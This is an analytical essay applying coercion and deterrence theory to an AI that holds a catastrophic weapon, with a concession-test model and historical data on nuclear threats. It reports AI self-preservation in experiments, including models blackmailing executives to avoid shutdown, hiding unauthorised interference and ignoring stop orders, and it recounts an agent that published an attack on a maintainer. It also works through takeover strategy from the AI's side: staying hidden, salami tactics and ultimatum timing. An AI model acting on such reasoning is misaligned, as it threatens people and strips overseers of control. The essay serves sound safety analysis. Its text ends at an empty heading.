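# Coercion and deterrence between an AI and humanity

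## What coercion is and when it works

Coercion is getting someone to choose what you want by threatening harm they can avoid by complying. Kidnappers, tax authorities and nuclear powers all use it. American strategists began to study it systematically during the Cold War, when they had to work out how a state could use weapons too destructive to fight with. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) traces the modern theory to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Later writers have mostly kept Schelling's terms.

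An AI might come to hold one devastating weapon while remaining dependent on humanity and weaker than it in every other way. The theory bears on the newer question of whether such an AI could extract concessions by threatening to use the weapon, and whether humanity could deter it by threatening the data centers it runs on. Anyone who had to answer such an ultimatum would first need to know what makes threats work.

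### Brute force and the power to hurt

Brute force means taking or destroying something directly, without needing the other side's consent, as when an army occupies a province. Schelling (1966) contrasted this with the power to hurt, which gains nothing directly and can only give people a reason to behave differently. He wrote in his book's opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, that "the power to hurt is bargaining power."

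A weak army can achieve little by force against a strong one, because the enemy's strength offsets its own. But a country's ability to hurt its enemy stays the same however badly the enemy can hurt it in return, although its willingness may change. Brute force also works only for goals that don't need the victim's cooperation. A police officer can knock a man out, but to make him walk to jail, the officer needs a hold that hurts when he resists and eases when he comes along. And while brute force succeeds by being used, the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, since a kidnapper who kills the hostage has nothing left to exchange for a ransom.

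Hurting someone is coercion only if the victim expects the harm and can avoid it by complying. Complying must also be less bad for the victim than the harm, and the coercer must care more about what the victim can do for it than about making the victim suffer. Coercion is therefore a danger from an AI that wants something people can supply, while an AI that simply wanted people dead would have little to bargain for.

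For most of history, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could hurt the enemy's people on a large scale. Germany tried to get around this with V-2 rockets, but Schelling thought their payload was not terrible enough. With nuclear weapons, a state can devastate a country whose forces it could not beat, so a very weak party could conceivably coerce a very strong one.

The case considered here is an extreme version of that. An AI has one weapon that could kill a large share of humanity. It has no army or industry of its own, and it depends on people to power, cool and repair the hardware it runs on. The argument doesn't depend on the kind of weapon.

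The case matters to the debate on decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. People in that debate usually picture a broad lead in technology, industry and arms. If an AI could force the same obedience with one weapon and a well-made threat, it could end human control while far short of such a lead.

### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from doing something they have not yet done. Compellence, Schelling's term, is a threat meant to make someone act or give up something they hold. An AI would be using deterrence if it threatened people to keep them from switching it off, and compellence if it threatened them to get control of a data center. The distinction is less clear when the target is already doing what the threat is meant to stop, as when an AI orders engineers to halt a shutdown they have begun.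 For this reason, Mueller's primer for military planners, *The Essence of Coercive Air Power*, treats deterrence and compellence as opposite ends of a continuum.

Compellence is usually harder than deterrence. States that try it succeed only about a third of the time, by one count that Biddle reports. Schelling gives several reasons in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*.

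Coercion, unlike deterrence, requires the coercer to move first. A car parked across a road deters other drivers without moving, because they would have to choose to hit it. A driver who wants the parked car gone has to approach so fast that only the person in it can prevent a crash. States usually coerce by starting something painful that they can sustain, such as a blockade, and continuing until the target yields. An AI with a single catastrophic weapon can't do this, because the weapon does all its harm at once. Schelling doubted that anyone could compel by threatening to throw a large bomb, because nobody would believe the threat until the bomb was in the air, when it would be too late to prevent the damage. That seems too strong as a general rule, since Mueller points out that even a small chance of enormous harm can be strongly coercive. But it does identify the AI's weakness, which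 is the difficulty of making its threat believable before carrying it out.

Compellence also needs a deadline, whereas a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely. Without a deadline, the target can keep putting off compliance, but if the deadline is too soon, the target can't comply in time. Many things an AI might want, such as new hardware or years of undisturbed operation, take far longer to deliver than an acute crisis can last. Schelling saw that a coercer in this position needs either a hostage or a threat it can renew. A weapon that the AI kept throughout would meet this need. But the AI would still have the weapon after people complied, which gives them reason to doubt that complying once would end the demands.

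A coercer also has to say how much compliance would be enough, and the target has to believe that it would be. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" leaves open how far. If an AI demanded "autonomy" or "cooperation", people wouldn't know what would satisfy it, or whether anything would.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how a coercer can get around some of these difficulties. American warnings had failed to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and the missiles would stay there unless President Kennedy acted. He ordered a naval blockade, which could not remove the missiles but put ships in place that could wait while the Soviet government decided whether its freighters would sail on into them. In Schelling's reading, Kennedy had found a compellent threat with some of the static quality of a deterrent one. His demand was also clear, quick to meet and fairly easy to check. Unlike an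 AI with only one weapon, Kennedy had a large navy and could escalate in several steps short of nuclear war.

Even so, the Soviet Union had to comply publicly. A state that refrains from attacking can say it never meant to attack, but the Soviet Union could not plausibly say it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. Giving in to compellence looks like submission, which gives a state another reason to resist.

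### Punishment and denial

A coercer can use punishment, which threatens the target with pain, or denial, which makes the target's plan unable to succeed. Mueller distinguishes both from destroying an enemy's forces, which does not depend on what the enemy decides. Denial is meant to convince the enemy that resistance will fail, so that it gives up early.

The choice between denial and punishment affects whether the target believes the threat. A coercer has a reason to carry out steps toward denial because they help it win by force if the target holds out. Pure punishment gains the coercer nothing once its demand has failed. Denial also seems to have the better record in conventional war. Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, examined more than thirty air campaigns and concluded that bombing coerces when it attacks the enemy's military strategy, and much less when it attacks the enemy's economy,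 people or leaders. It is uncertain how far this finding applies to a weapon that could kill a large share of humanity, because few of those campaigns threatened harm close to that scale.

The AI in this case can only punish. Biddle stresses how much a coercer gains from an army, which lets it take what it wants by force when threats fail. The AI can't fall back on force in this way. If it killed enough people to break humanity's power to resist, it would probably kill or scatter the people who keep its machines running.

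Humanity has more options. It could use brute force by destroying the AI's hardware. It could threaten the hardware to stop the AI from using or exploiting its weapon, a form of punishment called counter-deterrence below. Or it could try denial, by disabling the weapon or by protecting people well enough that the threat lost most of its effect.

### The concession test

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, models a threat as a small game. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish. Because punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, the threat is implausible at first. The threatener has to make it plausible enough to get the victim to comply, and simple arithmetic shows how plausible it must be.

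Let C be the target's loss from conceding, and D its loss if the coercer carries out the threat. Let q be the chance that the harm follows a refusal, and a the chance that it follows even after a concession. A target that refuses expects to lose qD. A target that concedes loses C for certain and still runs the chance a of losing D on top, so it expects to lose C + aD. If it weighs only expected loss, it concedes when

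C + aD < qD

Subtracting aD from both sides gives the concession test:

(q − a)D > C

The numbers below are purely illustrative. They set C at 30 and D at 100.

| q | a | Cost of conceding, C + aD | Cost of refusing, qD | (q − a)D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 40 | 50 | 40 | Concede |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 60 | 50 | 20 | Refuse |
| 0.25 | 0 | 30 | 25 | 25 | Refuse |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 75 | 70 | 25 | Refuse |

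When q is 0.5, raising a from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the target refuse instead of concede. The weapon, the demand and the danger of refusing are unchanged, but the target is less confident that it will be left alone if it concedes. Even complete confidence is not enough if the threat is too weak. When q is 0.25, the target refuses even if it is sure that conceding would keep it safe.

So a threat needs both credibility and assurance. Credibility is how likely the target thinks the threatener is to carry out the threat if the target refuses. Assurance is the promise, stated or implied, that the threatener will hold back if the target complies. The gap between q and a has to exceed C divided by D, which is 0.3 in these examples.

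The size of the demand matters as much as the size of the weapon. Mueller argues that whether a target gives in depends more than anything else on what the coercer is asking for. If an AI demanded something people valued almost as much as their lives, with C at 90, it would need a gap of more than 0.9 between q and a, so its threat would have to be nearly certain and its promise nearly perfect. A small demand needs only a small gap, and a more destructive weapon also reduces the gap required by raising D. But if q and a are equal, coercion fails however destructive the weapon is.

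Iraq seems to have faced something close to that equality in the 1990s. *When Do Threats Work?* (Pauly 2025) draws on captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers. Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons programs, though it had not disclosed everything, and its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors," and he chose to defy the demands.

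Pauly argues more broadly that coercers often cause this problem themselves, because the steps they take to make a threat more believable make the promise of restraint less believable. He calls this the assurance dilemma. In the last line of the table, for example, the AI does something reckless to prove that it is serious. This raises q from 0.5 to 0.7, but it also persuades people that the AI is dangerous whatever they do, which raises a from 0.1 to 0.45. The threat no longer works, even though it is more credible.

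*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) reports a similar tension in a survey experiment, which asked Americans about an imaginary dispute with China and varied China's power and record of restraint. Greater power made China's threats more believable and its assurances less so, while a record of restraint made its assurances more believable. Answers to a hypothetical are weak evidence of what a government would do in a real crisis, but the result suggests that an AI issuing its first ultimatum would have trouble making its assurances believable, because it would have no record of restraint and might gain power from getting what it demanded.

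An assurance can work even if the target doesn't fully believe it. The target in the top row of the table concedes despite believing there is a one in ten chance that it will be harmed anyway. Pauly notes that targets accept larger risks of this kind when the threatened punishment is more severe.

### What the test leaves out

The test treats C, what the target loses by giving in, as fixed, but a threat can raise C by making resistance a matter of pride. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s, used to say that the United States had no vital interest in Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast, but could not accept leaving it under duress. Schelling observed that more Chinese pressure only strengthened American resolve.

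The test also leaves out precedent, because it describes one coercer and one target meeting once. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when extortion pays, notes that in practice the signal sent to others can matter too. Other AIs, or people with weapons, would learn from a concession. The political scientist Todd Sechser has argued that weak states sometimes fight losing wars to discourage later demands. Cebul and colleagues think a simpler explanation is usually enough, which is that the target expects further demands whatever it does and so sees nothing to gain by yielding. An adviser would have to handle these two motives differently. Fear of setting a precedent belongs in C, and no promise from the AI would remove it, but better assurance might overcome distrust of the AI.

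The values of q and a are beliefs that can be wrong. For example, each side may think the other still has the last chance to prevent disaster. A government also consists of many people, who may respond differently to a threat. Schelling judged that nobody could have coerced Hitler, although some of Hitler's generals were open to pressure but lacked the organization to act on it. Humanity is far less unified than any government.

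The arithmetic is least reliable when the stakes are highest. It assumes that a loss twice as large is twice as bad, but an outcome no one survives may not belong on the same scale as one people could recover from. Suppose someone set D at 10,000 to reflect this and left C at 30. The test would then favor conceding whenever q exceeded a by more than 0.3 percentage points. Nobody could estimate an AI's intentions that precisely, so the answer would depend almost entirely on guesswork.

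## What an AI with one weapon could use a threat for

Whether to give in to a threat depends on C, the loss from conceding, and estimating C requires knowing what the AI is demanding. The kind of demand also determines which evidence applies, because deterrence tends to work better than compellence.

### Shulman's argument

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that one weapon could give an AI a lot of leverage. His scenario starts with AIs that have secretly taken over the computers they run on. They no longer have to obey anyone, but people can still destroy the servers until the AIs either control human society or have machines that can keep them running without it.

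An AI with a weapon that could kill most people could use the threat to gain time. Shulman thinks the weapon would put the AI on the level of the superpowers, which are careful with one another because each could destroy the others. A government that had planned to destroy the server farms if the AIs ever misbehaved would now risk losing most of its citizens by doing so, and it might well hesitate. The AI could use the delay to build robots and factories that would survive without people, while demanding that nobody interfere and promising to treat humanity well.

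Patel objected that a government should prefer losing most of its population to losing all power to the AI, since takeover is the AI's obvious aim. Shulman answered that leaders would be choosing under uncertainty. They could accept certain death now, or go on living, perhaps try to catch up, and hope that the AI's promises were true, which would be hard to check.

This answer assumes that refusal means certain death, which puts q close to 1. That is a strong assumption about an AI that needs people to keep its machines running. If leaders thought the AI would probably back down, refusing would look much better.

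Shulman also told Patel that the weapon alone would not be enough for a takeover, though it would give the AI significant influence and let it hold off many countermeasures. His fuller scenario adds other sources of power, including threats against individual leaders and offers of technology to rival states. Without those, it seems the AI could achieve only a standoff in which it keeps running. People, too, could use that time to look for the weapon or prepare ways to protect themselves from it.

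### Sorting the demand

One way to sort a demand is to ask what would happen if people did nothing.

When an AI that depends on people demands "do not shut me down", it needs them both to leave it alone and to keep working, possibly for years. The first part is deterrence, because a government can comply by doing nothing, and so without appearing to submit. The second part is necessary because the AI would eventually stop running if the technicians stopped coming to work, even if nobody attacked it.

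An AI might use a threat to demand resources or authority, such as chips, money, a power station or the legal right to give orders. This is compellence, because people would have to act to comply, and the AI would face all the usual difficulties of compellence.

People can meet some demands by doing nothing, but their position then weakens each month. The AI makes a series of small gains and uses its original threat to stop anyone from reversing them. Shulman's AI does this when it orders people not to interfere while it builds. The order has the form of deterrence, but it leaves people about as badly off as if they had handed over the factories.

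Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an AI orders a government to leave its servers on, deliver 50,000 new chips within sixty days, and not obstruct any construction it pays for. An adviser who treated this as one demand would have to recommend accepting or rejecting all of it. It is better to take it apart:

- The servers are already running, so leaving them on changes little in the short term, and the record of deterrence is the relevant guide.
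- Delivering the chips would be a large and visible act with a deadline, so the poorer record of compellence applies.
- The construction clause looks mildest, because it only asks the government to stand aside. It could still cost the most, since it might end the AI's dependence on people.

The government could leave the servers on for the time being while refusing the chips and the construction.

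### Salami tactics

Strategists call a series of small encroachments salami tactics, because each slice is too thin to seem worth a fight. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling gives the example of a child told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and before long the parent is only asking it to stay in view.

These tactics blur the line between deterrence and compellence because they change who has to act first. While a new data center is only a plan, the AI has to get someone to build it. Once the data center is running, people would have to act first by attacking it. The AI can then extend its existing threat to cover the new building and describe every step as self-defense.

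Germany's expansion in the 1930s followed this pattern. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a part of Germany that the Treaty of Versailles had closed to the German army. Britain and France protested but did not fight. Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, and that autumn it took the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, with British and French consent. Some of these gains made later ones harder to resist. Once Germany fortified the Rhineland, France had more difficulty helping its allies in the east, and Czechoslovakia lost its border defenses along with the Sudetenland. After Germany occupied Prague in March 1939, Britain and France promised to defend Poland, but Hitler invaded it that September.

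A target can go wrong by applying the concession test separately to each part of a demand. Suppose a government puts the harm D at 100 and the gap between q and a at 0.2. It refuses a demand that would cost it 30, because 0.2 × 100 is only 20. The AI then divides the demand into ten parts that cost 3 each. A threat to cause a catastrophe over so small a demand is less believable, so the gap falls to 0.05. But 0.05 × 100 is 5, which is more than 3, so the government concedes. If it reasons the same way about all ten parts, it gives up the full 30 it had refused at first.

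Its mistake is to set C at 3 when conceding the first part makes the others likely to follow. The opposite mistake is to treat every request as the start of a takeover, which would mean refusing even a replacement fan. A reasonable dividing line is whether a concession makes the AI less dependent on people. A spare part keeps the AI running but leaves it as dependent as before, while a factory that makes spare parts without human workers reduces its dependence.

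The comparison with Germany also understates humanity's leverage. Germany had an army that could march into the next territory, while an AI with only a weapon would need people to supply chips, connect power and pour concrete. Those people could slow it down by declining to help, without attacking anything.

### Whether an AI would announce itself

An AI with a terrible weapon could threaten people with it, but it could also stay hidden, strike without warning, gain power gradually or bargain openly.

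Shulman gives a strong reason for such an AI to stay hidden. Large server farms are few and easy to identify, so an AI is most vulnerable early on. If people believe that their AIs are loyal, they will go on building the computers, factories and robots needed for a takeover. Eventually a government might find that its largely automated military no longer obeyed orders. An AI that could get that far would gain nothing by sending an ultimatum years earlier, and doing so would put its servers at risk.

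Striking without warning looks much worse for an AI that still depends on people. *Extinction Attacks*, an essay on the choices open to a hostile superintelligence, lists ways an attack could go wrong. The weapon might kill far fewer people than the AI intended. More preparation would reduce that risk but give people more chances to notice. After a failed attack, the survivors would probably shut the AI down and delete its weights wherever they found them. Even a successful attack could destroy the data centers or leave nobody to maintain them. In the second case, the essay estimates that the AI would have a few years before too much of its hardware wore out.

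For this reason, according to the essay, an AI might prefer to wait. It could pursue its goals in secret on a small scale, or spend decades earning people's trust while they handed over more and more authority. It could also reveal itself and propose a deal. An AI that waits can still attack later, but one that reveals itself loses its secrecy, whether it makes a threat or a friendly offer.

Once people know about the weapon, open bargaining can be hard to tell apart from coercion. The difference is what the AI would do if people turned its offer down. The offer is a bargain if the AI would simply go without what it wanted, but even a politely worded offer is a threat if people would have to fear an attack for refusing.

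The argument for silence assumes that the AI has time and expects waiting to work. Shulman told Patel that some AIs might move early because newer models would otherwise replace them, or because people might discover them while they waited. If an AI needs three years of secrecy to become independent of people, and runs a 1% risk of discovery or replacement each month, it has about a 70% chance of lasting that long. If the monthly risk is 5%, the chance falls to about 16%. A threat with a 30% chance of success would therefore be a worse choice than waiting at the lower risk, but a better one at the higher risk.

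An AI with good prospects in hiding probably wouldn't send an ultimatum, so receiving one makes it more likely that the sender is unsure of success or short of time. This inference could be wrong, because the AI might have reasoned badly or the sender might be a person pretending to be an AI. Even an AI in a weak position could have a working weapon.

### What AI models have done so far

Researchers have mostly studied threats by AI models that are about to be replaced. The best-known experiments are in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played an email agent at a fictional company and learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and would shut the model down later that day. In the main version, the researchers also told the model to serve American interests, a goal that its replacement would not share.

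The researchers ran each model 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. In one message, a model threatened to expose the affair and added an assurance: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." When the researchers removed the goal and said that the replacement had the same priorities, Claude Opus 4 still used blackmail in 86% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in none. No model used blackmail when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals.

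These results fit the idea that an AI facing replacement might threaten people, but they are weak evidence of how often it would happen in practice. Anthropic deliberately closed off the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody could reach the rest of the board. Anthropic also kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. In a still more contrived version, the model could prevent its replacement by canceling a rescue and letting the executive die. Most of the ten models in that test did so at least some of the time, which suggests that they would use whatever method the scenario offered rather than favoring threats.

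In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared this whole area of research to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. They concluded that the methods used to study AI scheming did not support strong claims either way about whether current models scheme. Anthropic's control runs answer part of this criticism, but they don't make the scenario more realistic.

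It is also unclear whether the models took the scenario seriously. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to first decide whether it was being tested, the model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in an evaluation. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction, although a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior.

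Models seem to blackmail much less often when they have an alternative. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) describes an experiment by Gomez that offered ten models an outside channel for raising concerns. Blackmail fell from 38.73% of runs to 1.21%. In his own experiment, Hryszko changed only how the instructions described the model's relationship with its users, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of coercive responses fell from 41.5% to 19.0%. The other three models he tested produced too few coercive responses to show such an effect.

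Anthropic later investigated why its own models had done this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the behavior mostly to safety training that consisted largely of ordinary conversations and did not cover models acting on their own with tools. In unfamiliar situations, the models seem to have fallen back on what they had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. The paper also reports that training a model on scenarios much like the test reduced its misbehavior on the test but did little to improve its behavior elsewhere.

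That finding matters for interpreting *From 8B to Frontier* (2026), which reports a new round of the same tests on 22 models. The results differed sharply between developers. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never used blackmail, even when the researchers told them that no human would review their actions. Kimi K2.6 used it in 71% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 95% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99%. The low scores probably reflect some real improvement, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also scored zero, explicitly identified the scenario as a test. It might act differently in a scenario it didn't recognize as one.

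*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a newer scenario, a fictional AI laboratory about to run an experiment they objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those 19. Most of the other models that interfered told the team about it. In one run, Gemini reasoned that canceling the job openly would alert the staff, who would restart it. The case for an AI staying hidden rests on similar reasoning at a larger scale.

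Models that ignore an order to stop usually don't threaten anyone. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop orders into recorded tasks and gave seven models a way to check that the orders were genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of task. When the researchers removed the check, Claude Fable 5's failure rate on one set of tasks rose from zero to 23%. Most of the additional failures in these runs came from models that carried on working. But the models had no secret or weapon to threaten anyone with, so the absence of threats is weak evidence about what a model with leverage would do.

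In at least one real case, an AI agent has put pressure on a person. In February 2026 an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent searched for information about him and published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. He thought it unlikely that a person had told it to do this, but when he wrote his account he did not know who was running it. Lynch and colleagues describe the article as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. If so, the agent was bad at coercion, because it published the attack straight away instead of threatening to, and Shambaugh could no longer avoid the harm by giving in.

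## How often coercive threats have succeeded

The record of threats between states supports a starting estimate of about 20% for the chance that an ultimatum will make its target give something up. Other ways of counting give figures from 18% to 46%, and none of the cases involved an AI, so an adviser should revise the estimate readily given evidence about the particular threat.

### Sechser's dataset

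The databases scholars usually use do not separate compellence from deterrence. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 episodes to study compellence on its own. In each, one or more states demanded that another state make a material change, such as giving up territory or reversing a policy, and threatened military force if it refused.

Sechser's definition excludes warnings against actions the target has not yet taken, such as the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning to American forces not to cross into North Korea. It also excludes threats between states already at war, threats without an explicit demand, threats against groups that are not states, and demands that a target accept the loss of something the challenger has already taken. It includes probable bluffs, because it is often clear only in hindsight that a threat was a bluff.

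Under these rules, the dataset covers demands like the one for new chips, but it gives no success rate for demands to leave existing servers running or to leave alone a data center that the AI has already had built.

The target complied with the main substance of the demands in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4%. Partial compliance counts as failure. If success also requires that the challenger did not use force, the rate falls to a little over 30%, close to the one-third that Biddle reports.

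Challengers that had nuclear weapons when their target had none succeeded in 6 of 33 episodes (18.2%), compared with 81 of 177 (45.8%) in all other episodes. The six successes were Soviet threats against France in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and American threats against the Dominican Republic in 1961 and against Haiti, Yugoslavia and Iraq in the 1990s. Sechser thinks only the 1956 threat could plausibly have invoked nuclear weapons.

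The lower success rate of nuclear challengers does not show that nuclear weapons make threats backfire. Challengers that spent more on their militaries than their targets did also succeeded less often, in 36.2% of episodes against 59.6% for the rest, so the pattern may have more to do with strength in general. Nuclear and non-nuclear challengers also come from different periods. The 177 episodes include the years between the world wars, when nobody had a nuclear weapon and Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union made many demands of weaker neighbors.

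### Why nuclear weapons may add little

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argue that a compellent threat works best when the challenger could seize what is in dispute and would suffer little from carrying out the threat. Nuclear threats meet neither condition, because nuclear weapons are no use for rescuing hostages or taking a city intact, and a state that used them to win a dispute could expect sanctions, isolation and new enemies.

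In *Standoffs* (2017), a chapter of their later book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Fuhrmann add that a coercer's survival is rarely at stake. They list 41 failed threats by nuclear-armed challengers, and the challenger's government was not in danger in any of them. Some of the demands were small. North Korea refused to release the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968, and Iran refused to release the American embassy hostages in 1979, although complying would have had little material effect on either North Korea or Iran.

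By the stricter measure of success, nuclear-armed challengers succeeded in 20% of cases and other challengers in 32%. After Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for the stakes, conventional power and several other factors, a gap of 12 percentage points remained, but it could easily have arisen by chance. Nuclear weapons therefore gave challengers no detectable advantage in their data. The result held when they relaxed the measure to allow partial compliance and limited uses of force.

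Most of these threats had little to do with nuclear weapons. South Africa, for example, is on the list for demanding that its neighbors stop supporting rebels. The book also examines individual crises to study nuclear threats. Downes and Glaser report in *Compelling with the Bomb?* that the book looks at 19 possible cases. After it sets aside those in which the nuclear threat was absent or purely deterrent, about half a dozen remain, and most of the threats in these remaining cases failed.

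The chapter's list of ten successes is a different count because it covers every success by a nuclear-armed challenger, whether or not anyone mentioned nuclear weapons, and counts a joint threat once for each challenger. The ten successes come from seven crises, and only two of those, Suez in 1956 and Cuba in 1962, involved even an implied threat of nuclear attack. The chapter's lists contain 51 threats in total and a footnote gives 49, but the success rate is about 20% either way.

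Accounts differ on how Sechser and Fuhrmann classify the Soviet nuclear threat against China during the 1969 border conflict. Downes and Glaser write in one passage that Sechser and Fuhrmann concede the threat worked, and in a footnote that they code it as a failure. According to *Standoffs*, their book classifies the case as "apparently successful." That leaves at most three successful nuclear threats, all of them open to dispute.

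### The case that nuclear threats work

Matthew Kroenig, Hans Noel and Miriam Krieger reanalyzed Sechser's data in *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014) and accept that nuclear-armed challengers do not succeed at a higher rate than non-nuclear ones. Since 1945, nuclear-armed challengers have succeeded in 10 of 49 attempts (20%) and non-nuclear challengers in 16 of 69 (23%). Over the whole period from 1918, non-nuclear challengers succeeded 32% of the time, so much of the apparent nuclear disadvantage seems to come from including the years before 1945.

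One objection to using a success rate is that it ignores how often states make threats. Nuclear-armed states attempted compellence about once in 1,000 opportunities, and other states about once in 16,000. As a result, nuclear-armed states succeeded about once in 5,000 opportunities, compared with once in 69,000 for other states. Nuclear-armed states never tried to compel a state with more nuclear weapons than they had.

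Nuclear weapons may not have caused this pattern. The United States and the Soviet Union had worldwide interests and large conventional forces, and would probably have threatened other countries often even without nuclear weapons. After adjusting for other causes of crises, Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely to make threats. In any case, an adviser who has already received an ultimatum needs the success rate per threat, while the rate per opportunity matters more to someone deciding how much effort to spend on keeping such a weapon away from an AI.

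A 2009 study by the political scientists Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal used a different database, which covers international crises in general. According to Downes and Glaser's summary, the study found that states with nuclear weapons were more likely to prevail over states without them, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had them. However, a state can prevail in a crisis without making a successful threat. *Standoffs* reports that about 85% of the entries in that database contain no coercive threat. Databases of this kind also tend to count military victories as successes. The United States won the 1991 Gulf War, for instance, but it had to fight because Iraq had rejected its ultimatum.

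Downes and Glaser think both camps have drawn conclusions from the wrong cases. They kept only those in which a state demanded a change and threatened, in words or by its actions, to use nuclear weapons. They found ten such threats since 1945 and judge that three succeeded:

- In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and warned Japan to expect more atomic attacks unless it surrendered. Japan's leaders believed the warning. But the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria three days after Hiroshima, and historians still disagree about which event did more to bring about the surrender.
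- In October 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove his missiles from Cuba because he expected an American invasion to lead to nuclear war. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.
- In 1969 the Soviet Union wanted China to reopen talks about their border. In June, Soviet bombers practiced attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities, and China still refused to talk. In August, Soviet diplomats asked other governments how they would react to a real attack. When Chinese leaders learned of this, they began evacuating cities, and in October they agreed to negotiate. They then gave up nothing in the talks.

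Downes and Glaser count Suez, the only one of Sechser's six cases that might have been a nuclear success, as a failure. Britain and France called off their attack on Egypt after the Soviet Union threatened them with rockets, but Downes and Glaser attribute this to American economic pressure and describe the Soviet threat as a bluff.

| Source | Threats counted | Nuclear challengers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
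| Sechser | All compellent threats, 1918–2001; full compliance | 6 of 33 (18%), non-nuclear targets only | 81 of 177 (46%) |
| *Standoffs* | Same period; full compliance without force | 20% | 32% |
| Kroenig and colleagues | Since 1945 | 10 of 49 (20%) | 16 of 69 (23%) |
| Downes and Glaser | Nuclear threats only, since 1945 | 3 of 10 (30%) | – |

The figure of 3 in 10 is very rough. Even if the ten threats were a random sample, which they are not, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 65%. The count also depends on how each threat is judged. Someone who credits the Soviet invasion with Japan's surrender would count 2 successes in 10. Someone who drops the two threats that Downes and Glaser say barely qualify would count 3 in 8.

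Their account of when nuclear threats work is more useful than the percentage. They expect a threat to be more believable when the challenger has a great deal at stake, has no easy way to get what it wants by conventional means, and has little to fear from retaliation. They also think a threat is more likely to work when it surprises the target, who may suddenly find itself outmatched. A target that expected the threat and stayed in the dispute anyway is probably determined to resist.

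### Threats that never enter the data

These rates cover only threats that were made and recorded. Historians cannot see the disputes in which one side gave way before the other threatened it. Suppose a weapon frightens 100 governments. Sixty give way without a threat. The other 40 are threatened, and 8 of them give way. A dataset would show 8 successes in 40 attempts, or 20%, although the weapon had changed the behavior of 68 of the 100 governments.

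Downes and Glaser doubt that states have often conceded to nuclear powers before being threatened. States would expect nuclear threats only over very important issues, and a concession on such an issue would be easy to notice. A government also has reason to wait, since the threat may never come, and if it does, the government can usually still concede. Some scholars suggest that the United States recognized communist China partly because China had built nuclear weapons, but Downes and Glaser point out that there are many other explanations.

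Their argument is less reassuring when applied to an AI. Officials who suspected that an AI had a terrible weapon might quietly drop a plan to restrict it, and outsiders might never learn why. Small concessions like this would be easy to miss and could accumulate.

Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are. States choose whom to threaten, and they may avoid targets that seem sure to refuse. Suppose that only 10 of 100 possible targets would yield, and that a challenger threatens 20 of them, including all 10. Half of its threats would succeed, but a threat against a target chosen at random would have only a 10% chance of success.

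The effect can run the other way if strong states save their threats for the hardest disputes. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for this in *Standoffs*. Only 51% of demands by nuclear-armed challengers concerned territory or leadership, the issues states usually care about most, compared with 72% of demands by other challengers. A statistical model that estimated both the chance of a threat and the chance of its success gave much the same result as before. These checks make it less likely that difficult disputes explain the poor nuclear record, although territory and leadership are only a crude measure of how much a state cares.

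An AI would have less choice than a state about whom to threaten and when. It could not choose a weaker humanity, although it might single out one government or company, and a planned shutdown might dictate its timing. Its ultimatum might also be a sign of weakness. Neither this limited choice nor this possible weakness matches how states have chosen their targets.

### Simulated crises between AI models

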